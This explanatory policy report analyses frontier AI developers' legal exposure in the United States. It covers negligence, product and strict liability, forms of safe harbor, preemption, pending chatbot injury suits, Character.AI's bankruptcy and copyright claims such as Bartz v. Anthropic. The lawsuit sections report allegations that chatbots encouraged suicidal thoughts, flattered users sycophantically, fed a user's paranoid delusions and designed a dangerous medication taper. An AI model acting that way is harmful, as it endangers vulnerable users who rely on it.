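# How Large Frontier AI Developers' Liability Exposure Is, and Whether Safe Harbors Attract Them

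## What can AI developers be held liable for, and what would a safe harbor change?

In the United States, people injured by a company can sue it for money, and state governments can sue it for breaking their laws. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), face both kinds of suit. Several writers on AI policy have proposed that developers accept oversight, for instance by letting officials or outside auditors test their models and read their internal records, in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. Lawyers call this kind of protection, which a company gets only if it meets stated conditions, a safe harbor.

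Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes ordinary liability as a stick and immunity from it as a carrot, because companies with less to fear from lawsuits would, in principle, be more open about how they work. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, sketches a compromise in which developers accept a central regulator in exchange for a complete safe harbor or firm limits on what they can owe. Schemes of the kind Haykel reviews are voluntary, so a developer that sees too little benefit can stay out. That decision depends a good deal on the developer's exposure, meaning what it may have to pay because of legal claims, counting both likely and unlikely losses. If the exposure is small, or if the safe harbor covers the wrong part of it, officials have little to offer. Because the proposals are American, the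 relevant exposure depends mainly on US law.

### The routes to liability

Most injury suits rest on tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to persons or property. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each of the fifty states has its own version.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and a plaintiff must prove four elements, listed in Justia's *Torts Cases Outline*: duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it will help people write malicious software, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm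 that wrecks a factory's machines. The factory's owner must show that the developer owed it a duty of care. This is usually easy, because a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. Breach is harder to prove. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that a court compares what the developer did with what a careful company would have done, weighing how foreseeable and grave the danger was and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. The owner must also show damages, which here are the wrecked machines, and causation, meaning that the machines would not have been wrecked without the breach.

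Developers may not be liable when a third party misuses their models. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend is for courts to clear a defendant if a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies will struggle to argue this because they have publicly warned about misuse. But some courts have protected manufacturers, such as gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states may well split over AI in the same way. Liability also depends on the type of harm, since negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing doctrine gives the customer no claim against anyone.

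Product liability is a seller's liability for harm from a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or a missing warning. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service, though Ramakrishnan thinks recent rulings may signal a shift toward treating it as a product. If an agent that can delete files without asking wipes a hospital's medication records, and a patient gets the wrong drug as a result, the patient could argue that the agent's design was defective. Under the risk-utility test, it was defective if a reasonable alternative, such as asking for confirmation before deleting files, would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. The patient could also argue failure to warn if the developer knew that the agent sometimes deleted the wrong folder and told nobody.

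Product liability is less strict than people often say. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law guide judges, adopted the risk-utility test for design defects in 1998, and Ramakrishnan finds that this test and the one for warnings come quite close to negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues still count product liability as a significant extra risk for developers, because some states keep stricter versions. But it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, so victims would have to rely on negligence if thieves stole a model from the developer's servers, or if a model did harm while running only inside the company.

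Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, and it applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. The owners of those machines must show that the containment was careless if they sue for negligence, but under strict liability they would need to show only that the worm came from the lab and did the damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wants strict liability for frontier developers because it would give them a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Ramakrishnan objects that general-purpose models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, so a company that must pay for all the harm but collects only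 part of the benefit will hold back useful functions, such as frank answers about medicine doses.

For now the advocates of strict liability are asking for a change in the law. Courts look at the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, the social value of the activity and how common it is, and they are reluctant to add anything to the list. They also tend not to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands. (Disasters raise further problems, above all whether the company could pay.)

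Legislatures can create liability that requires no proof of loss. One form is statutory damages, a sum awarded per violation or per work, as in copyright law. If a statute set damages of $5,000 for each child whose voice recordings a chatbot company kept without permission, a company that kept recordings of 2,000 children would owe $10 million, even if no family had lost money. Another form is a civil penalty, a fine that a government wins in a civil case. If a state penalized developers for not following their published safety plans, and one skipped a test it had promised in its plan, the state's attorney general could sue for the penalty without showing that anyone was hurt.

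A plaintiff who wins a tort suit gets compensatory damages, which cover medical bills, lost earnings, repairs, and pain and suffering. The plaintiff also gets punitive damages if the defendant showed reckless indifference to others. A developer that tests for a danger and records what it finds creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which can help a plaintiff show that indifference. For this reason, Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of tort suits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This is a decent argument for tying legal protection to officials' access to records, since a company has some reason never to create the records that officials would most like to read.

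The value of a safe harbor depends on how much protection it adds to the defenses developers already have. Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, as Hyperdimensional notes, though bystanders haven't agreed to those terms. A user's own fault can also reduce or eliminate an award. By Haykel's tally, 12 states reduce a plaintiff's award in proportion to her share of the fault, and 33 more do the same but give her nothing once that share reaches about half. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. Haykel thinks developers will often be able to attribute half the fault to the user. Developers can also offer their compliance with applicable regulations as evidence of reasonable care, though by default it isn't conclusive.

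### The forms that protection can take

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she can safely take with another medicine. The answer is wrong, and she needs a liver transplant as a result. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $3 million. If a jury sided with her, it would award that amount plus $5 million for pain and suffering, and $4 million in punitive damages because the developer knew about the fault. If she has a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected payment is $6 million before lawyers' fees.

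Immunity bars a type of claim altogether. If a statute gives immunity to developers that pass an audit, the judge dismisses the plaintiff's suit near the start, and the developer pays for a few weeks of its lawyers' time. The plaintiff, or the plaintiff's insurer, bears the loss.

A damages cap still lets her sue but limits what she can collect. Many states already cap damages in tort cases. Caps matter most for the largest claims. A $20 million cap would not affect her case, but it would greatly reduce the exposure of a company worried about a billion-dollar verdict.

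An affirmative defense is one the developer must raise and prove. A plaintiff may establish every element of negligence and still lose if the developer shows that it held a valid safety certificate and complied with the certificate's terms. Much of the trial then concerns compliance. The developer has to produce its records, and it pays legal fees for longer than it would under immunity.

Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court treats the developer as careful until the plaintiff shows otherwise. She would have to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of the presumption depends on how much extra evidence the statute requires from her. One internal email about the dosage fault might be enough. Legislatures can also create a presumption against the developer. Haykel suggests that they presume the developer liable when a plaintiff shows that her injury resulted from an AI agent's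 departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice.

Leniency from regulators does not affect her suit. An agency might reduce a fine for a company that reports a fault promptly, or let a company test a product under relaxed rules in a "sandbox". RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists sandboxes alongside safe harbors in its summary of a panel discussion.

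| Protection | Assumption | Expected payment to the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Even chance of a $12 million award | $6 million |
| Immunity | Judge dismisses the claim | $0 |
| Damages cap | Same odds, $2 million limit | $1 million |
| Affirmative defense | Developer has an 80% chance of proving it | $1.2 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Her odds fall from 50% to 35% | $4.2 million |
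| Leniency from regulators | No effect on her claim | $6 million |

These figures are all invented, and changing them can change the ranking. If the cap were raised to $5 million, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million, about twice what it would pay with the affirmative defense. Few such cases would reach a verdict, because the vast majority of viable tort claims settle. In practice, then, the protection works by lowering the sum a plaintiff's lawyer will accept.

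Exceptions can matter more than the choice among these forms. One proposal that Haykel reviews withdraws immunity from a developer that acted recklessly. The developer in the example knew about the fault, which is why punitive damages are possible, and under that exception her suit would probably go ahead for the full $12 million. A safe harbor with this exception is most dependable when the developer behaved well and had a fair chance of winning anyway, and much less useful against the verdicts that executives presumably worry about.

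The public gives something up too. The woman loses some or all of her compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company with a conditional shield has less reason to exceed the stated requirements, so safety practice could stay at whatever level the rules specify. Haykel doubts it is prudent to shield developers at all while the science of making AI agents reliable is so immature.

### Why preemption is a different kind of relief

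Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Developers sometimes ask for preemption together with immunity, but the two remove different burdens. Immunity removes a claim that an injured person would otherwise have, while preemption removes a state's rule. If Congress preempted state laws on safety reporting, developers could stop filing those reports without risking state penalties, but the woman with the liver transplant could still sue. If Congress instead gave developers immunity from injury suits and did nothing else, she would have no case, but developers would still have to file the state reports.

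Federal immunity and preemption overlap because tort law is state law. A federal immunity from tort suits has to override state law, and a preemption clause that covers state rules on "liability" could, depending on its wording, end many injury suits even if it never mentions immunity. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a 2026 federal proposal that would preempt only state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and would leave general law alone. State legislatures can offer developers less protection, because they can block claims under their own tort law but not claims under another state's law or federal law, such as copyright.

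Preemption also tends to help every developer, including those that refuse oversight, so it is awkward to trade for cooperation. It can still be part of a deal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that part of the incentive for companies to deal with the federal government should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would allow only narrow preemption, and only alongside a strong federal framework. If Congress preempted state AI rules without requiring anything in return, officials who wanted access to developers could offer only relief from the remaining lawsuits.

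## How much have lawsuits over chatbot injuries cost developers?

No developer has disclosed what it has paid over a chatbot injury. No jury has yet decided such a case, and the parties to the best-known settlement kept its terms secret. The cost so far is therefore mostly lawyers' fees, plus potential liability from a growing number of unresolved claims. Nearly all of those claims are against OpenAI. If the pending claims against it go roughly as recent social media suits have, they might cost it between $70 million and $420 million, with a small chance of much more.

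### The suits so far

The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself, and she alleges that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built a chatbot model. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Garcia's lawyers reported in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that Google and the founders remained defendants.

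A ruling of this kind means only that the plaintiff could win if she proved her allegations. Garcia never had to prove hers because, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes, the parties agreed to settle. They did not disclose the amount.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also argue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This argument helps them plead a design defect because they can point to a safer alternative that the company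 had already built.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

Other plaintiffs blame chatbots for violence against third parties. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 suit, a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI called her abuse notice "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing about the account, according to Bloomberg Law's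 *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A widow is suing in Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

The largest group of these cases comes from one attack. On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people and wounded dozens more, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In April, families filed seven federal suits in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and told nobody (Michigan Public, 2026). Another 30 suits followed in September (The Guardian, 2026). The plaintiffs in those suits also allege that OpenAI's public relations officials, including Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes that description of its decision-making, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs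 put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The range of alleged injuries is widening too. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In March 2026 a Florida man's family sued Google in what Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes as apparently the first wrongful death suit over the Gemini chatbot.

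### Who faces how many cases

California lets one judge manage similar suits from several counties through a coordination proceeding. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, but the parties share the exchange of evidence and argue common legal questions once. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, including the Raine and Adams cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports 12.

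Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the proceeding included 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The new plaintiffs include the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, so potential plaintiffs are not limited to Americans.

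| Defendant | Private injury suits pending in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 coordinated in San Francisco; 37 filed over Tumbler Ridge; at least 2 others in federal court |
| Microsoft | Co-defendant in some of the coordinated suits |
| Google | At least 1, over Gemini |
| Character.AI | Several, on hold because of its bankruptcy |

Some of the September suits against OpenAI may also be counted among the 33, but the overlap is probably small because about two dozen cases were already pending in July. The total seems to be between 63 and 72 suits, or roughly 70. None of the suits described here names Anthropic, Meta or xAI as the maker of the chatbot.

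OpenAI asked a federal court to pause one suit over the Adams killing in favor of the state proceeding, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, Daily Journal reported. OpenAI must now defend itself over the same deaths in two courts, and a win in one may not end the other case.

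### The contested legal steps

Whether a chatbot is a product matters more in California than in most states. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability. Defendants can also cite Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, a 1991 federal appeals case in which people became badly ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The families respond that they are challenging OpenAI's design choices, such as prioritizing emotional intimacy over safety.

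In Garcia, Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design, but not to the extent that the complaint concerned ideas or expression within the app, according to Winston & Strawn's summary. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. The Lebanese family's case is harder to classify because they allege both that ChatGPT made "dark philosophical statements" to their son and that OpenAI designed it to deepen his engagement. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly draft complaints around guardrails, default settings and marketing so that their cases look less like disputes over content.

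Conway's ruling doesn't bind Schulman or any other California judge. Even if OpenAI wins this point, the negligence claims would remain.

**Is the output protected speech?** Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss that the First Amendment barred every tort claim against it, because each one in effect targeted expression. This argument has decent precedent in McCollum v. CBS, a 1988 case in which a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a second argument, that restricting a chatbot also infringes its users' freedom to receive information. This second argument doesn't depend on treating the language model as a speaker.

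Plaintiffs reply that a songwriter chooses a song's words, whereas nobody at the company chose or even saw the words the chatbot sent to a particular child. They also describe the wrong as conduct rather than speech. The Florida widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Garcia, Conway refused to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains, but she ruled early in the case and said she could revisit the question. The case then settled, which ended any chance of an appeal.

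If an appeals court accepted the speech defense, developers would be nearly immune from liability for what their chatbots write, without having to accept any oversight. Claims about age checks or failures to alert someone would probably survive. A developer that expects to win this argument has less reason to accept the conditions of a safe harbor.

**Does Section 230 apply?** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue Facebook over another user's post. The statute doesn't protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information, which makes it harder for chatbot developers to use, because their own models compose the sentences. A developer could still argue that its chatbot only recombines other people's text in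 response to a user's prompt.

Section 230 looks like a weak defense in most of the suits described above. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss Garcia, which suggests that its lawyers thought the defense was weak. During argument in Gonzalez v. Google in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not cover AI-generated text, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that question. The defense is more promising where a chatbot repeats a web page that it found through search, or where a user wrote the character's instructions.

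Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which cuts off the liability of anyone whose carelessness preceded it. The exceptions, which vary by state, cover defendants who had custody or professional care of the person and defendants whose conduct produced an impulse the person could not resist. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's supreme court held that pastors who counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's developer has less of a duty to users than a pastor has to the people he counsels.

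OpenAI also disputes the facts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in its answer to the Raines, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The family's best reply is that the pastors never helped anyone plan a death. If a chatbot did so while the user was telling it what he intended, a court could hardly call the suicide unforeseeable, because a careful company would have guarded against that risk. Conway let Garcia's wrongful death claim proceed, so she accepted that causation was at least possible on the facts alleged, but no court has gone further.

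Most suits over a suicide depend on relatives' memories, but in chatbot cases both sides can read the chat logs to a jury. The same log may help the developer by showing a hundred referrals to a hotline and hurt it by showing one shocking reply.

When the user killed someone else, the plaintiff must also show that the developer had a duty to act, because people ordinarily have no duty to control or report others. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge families have a stronger case that OpenAI knew of the danger if they can prove that it had flagged the user's account and debated whether to report it. They can also cite Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to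 protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. It is unclear whether a court would extend that duty to a software company.

A developer can win on these points and still pay a lot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) observes that defendants may win on legal doctrine only after facing extensive demands for evidence about their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. Officials would want to see much the same records under a safe harbor, so immunity would remove one way those records are now disclosed.

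### What the pending cases could cost

With no chatbot verdict and no published settlement, the nearest guide to price is the litigation over social media, in which young users say that platforms designed their products to be addictive. One plaintiff, whom the court papers call K.G.M., had the first coordinated trial in California. TikTok and Snap settled with her on the eve of jury selection, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants and about 1,000 other cases waiting, according to Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Juries in California and New Mexico found against social media companies in March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports. News reports put K.G.M.'s award at $6 million, half of it punitive damages. (The New Mexico case was the state's own, so it says little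 about what a family might get.)

It is debatable how well the $6 million award predicts awards against chatbot developers. K.G.M. is alive, while many of the chatbot plaintiffs have lost a child or a parent, and juries tend to award more for a death. Section 230 is also a more serious obstacle in the social media cases, since other users supply most of what appears on those platforms. Both differences point to larger awards against chatbot developers. On the other hand, the social media plaintiffs spent years gathering internal documents before they reached a jury, and lawyers usually try hard to put a strong case first, so the average claim is worth less than the one that goes to trial.

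California juries also divide fault. If a jury assigned half the fault to the user, $6 million in compensatory damages would fall to $3 million.

The table multiplies three case counts by three average payments. The averages include cases that plaintiffs lose, so an average of $1 million could mean that one plaintiff in six collects K.G.M.'s award and the others get nothing. The $30 million average is five times her award and represents a series of large verdicts from angry juries.

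| Number of cases | $1 million each | $6 million each | $30 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (coordinated suits only) | $33 million | $198 million | $990 million |
| 70 (all pending against OpenAI) | $70 million | $420 million | $2.1 billion |
| 1,000 (as many as the California social media cases) | $1 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion |

The figure in the bottom right cell is very unlikely, because when claims run into the thousands, many are weak, and companies usually settle them in bulk for far less than the early verdicts. The middle row is more useful, and its first two columns give the range at the start of this section. I left out lawyers' fees, which could add tens of millions.

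The total depends heavily on single events. The Tumbler Ridge attack produced 37 suits, more than all the cases now coordinated in San Francisco. Those suits may cost developers less than that many otherwise would, because a California judge could decide that Canadian law governs injuries suffered in Canada, and Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering at well under half a million US dollars.

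Punitive damages could push a single verdict far above these averages. The US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory award. A family awarded $5 million in compensatory damages could therefore receive another $45 million if jurors believed that executives had ignored their own safety team, which is almost exactly what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are trying to prove.

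The value of a safe harbor depends more on how many new claims arrive each year than on the pending total, because legislatures usually change liability only for the future. About 20 suits joined the coordinated group between January and December 2026, and the Tumbler Ridge families filed 37. At the same average payments of $1 million and $6 million, about 57 new suits a year would cost between $57 million and $342 million. A safe harbor that barred all private injury suits would be worth about that much a year to OpenAI, plus its legal fees, and far less to a developer that nobody is suing.

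### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company sell or reorganize its business under a court's protection. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. The headline of CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) mentions only the lawsuits, which may lead readers to conclude that the families' suits caused the bankruptcy.

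Character.AI's accounts suggest that operating costs were the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, about $9.5 million a month in total. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so it would have lost at least $4 million a month even without the lawsuits.

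The same figures put a rough ceiling on the company's legal bill. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Even with revenue at its peak, it would have spent at most about $14.3 million a month, which leaves less than $5 million for lawyers and everything else. The legal bill was probably well below that.

The lawsuits may have harmed the company beyond legal fees. After families had sued, it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025, which lost it some of its audience. Investors also had reason to hesitate to fund a company facing an unknown number of death claims. It is hard to say how much either effect mattered, because the company spent so much more than it earned that it would have struggled to raise money anyway.

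The bankruptcy also shows how little an injured family may collect from a small company. The filing automatically paused the suits. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Families with unpaid claims must generally wait until any lender that holds collateral is paid, then share what is left with other creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have reserved the right to object to the sale.

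Six awards the size of K.G.M.'s would have exceeded the auction price, while OpenAI could presumably pay them without much trouble. Protection from injury suits is therefore worth more to a company like Character.AI, relative to the company's size, than to OpenAI. But Character.AI had already cut costs by adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, so officials who want to inspect the most capable systems would have gained little from a deal with it.

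## How large are the copyright claims, and would a safe harbor cover them?

The largest known payment by a frontier developer over its models is for copyright claims. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites, more than three times the upper estimate of $420 million for the injury suits pending against OpenAI. Other copyright owners are demanding billions more, though no developer is known to have paid them anything yet. A safe harbor would probably not cover these claims, because the best-known proposals deal with harm that models cause and leave out copyright.

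### How copyright damages grow

A copyright owner who wins in court can ask for actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages instead. Actual losses are usually small for a single book, since the developer avoided paying perhaps $20 for a copy. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work. They can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The jury picks a figure within the range.

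Copyright law allows one award of statutory damages per work, however many times the work was copied. BMG's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic copied BMG's songs when it acquired them, again when it cleaned the data, and again when it trained its Claude models. Even if all of that is true, BMG would get only one award per song. The total therefore depends on how many different works a developer used, and developers train models on millions of works.

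Copyright owners generally qualify for statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. Most people who write on the web never register their work, so they can claim only their actual losses. Book and music publishers register routinely, which is one reason the largest claims come from them. A separate provision adds $2,500 to $25,000 each time someone removes copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work.

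Juries sometimes choose figures in the upper part of the range. In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay record companies $1 billion for its customers' piracy of about 10,000 songs, or nearly $100,000 per song. An appeals court later threw out the award, but the law firm that won it now represents several music publishers suing Anthropic.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. The company had built its collection by buying and scanning print books and by downloading as many as 7 million more books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror.

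In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training Claude on books was fair use (Fortune, 2025). Fair use lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. According to Tannenbaum Helpern's *Billions for Books* (2025), Alsup also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. But he held that the company "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic settles high-profile class action lawsuit alleging copyright infringement*, 2025).

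Anthropic had won on training, the practice its business depends on, but still faced a trial over where it got the books. It could have avoided that trial cheaply. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Bloomberg Law that Anthropic "should've just bought them", and that books average about $20.

Alsup then certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and expanded the dispute from a handful of titles to hundreds of thousands. Few authors would hire a lawyer and spend years in court over one book. In a class action they don't have to, and a single jury's decision applies to every book on the list.

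Anthropic told the trial and appeals courts that the class action posed a "death knell" for the company, SiliconANGLE reported. It also said in a filing that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle and might otherwise owe as much as $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). Damages of $150,000 for each of 7 million books would total roughly that amount. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, estimated potential damages of more than $900 billion if a jury found willful infringement.

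Both figures were far too high for the class that settled. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers only books that have a standard identification number and whose owners registered them in time. The final list has 482,460 books.

| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a copy | $20 | $9.6 million |
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
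| Maximum without willfulness | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum with willfulness | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement came to about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Alsup had already rejected the fair use defense for the pirated library, so Anthropic was fairly likely to owe at least the $362 million. The maximum was much less likely. The federal appeals court that covers California held in Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022) that the Constitution can limit statutory damages when thousands of small violations add up to an enormous sum.

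Class certification put Anthropic in real danger, though the company also had every reason to describe its position as desperate. Companies normally can't appeal a class certification until the case ends. One way to appeal earlier is to show that certification will force a settlement whatever the merits, which lawyers call the death knell argument, and Anthropic was making it. The company had about $5 billion in annualized revenue and was losing money, so even $30,000 a book would have cost it almost three years of revenue. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes the case as "bet-the-company" litigation and suggests this is why Anthropic settled after winning on training.

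After the settlement, Tod Cohen, a lawyer who was not involved in the case, pointed out that $1.5 billion was less than 1% of Anthropic's valuation at the time, $183 billion. This is consistent with what Anthropic had told the courts, because the company was describing the verdict it might face if it didn't settle. A developer would accept some oversight to avoid a likely cost of 1% of its value, and perhaps a good deal more to avoid a small chance of ruin.

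Anthropic agreed to pay in four installments: $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and two payments of $450 million. It made the first $450 million payment on August 19, 2026, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If it paid the first two installments on schedule, it has paid $1.05 billion plus interest. The rest is due by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a stock offering that raises at least $10 billion. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* suggests that the earlier deadline, set by the offering, will apply.

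The $1.5 billion settlement total is unlikely to change. Two appeals filed in August challenge only the lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also gets no refund for unclaimed books. Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the books by April, according to MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026).

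The settlement gives Anthropic limited protection. It releases only claims over the listed books, and only for conduct through August 25, 2025. It does not license future training, and copyright owners can still sue over Claude's outputs. Authors could also opt out. Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026) describes a suit by some who did, seeking up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works, or about $75 million in total.

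### The fair use rulings

Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the settlement means no appeals court will review it. Days after Alsup ruled, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different approach to piracy, the issue that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and ruled for Meta in a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains that the plaintiffs in that case also complained about pirated copies, but Chhabria thought this did "not move the needle", given how different Meta's use was from the original and how little harm the plaintiffs had shown.

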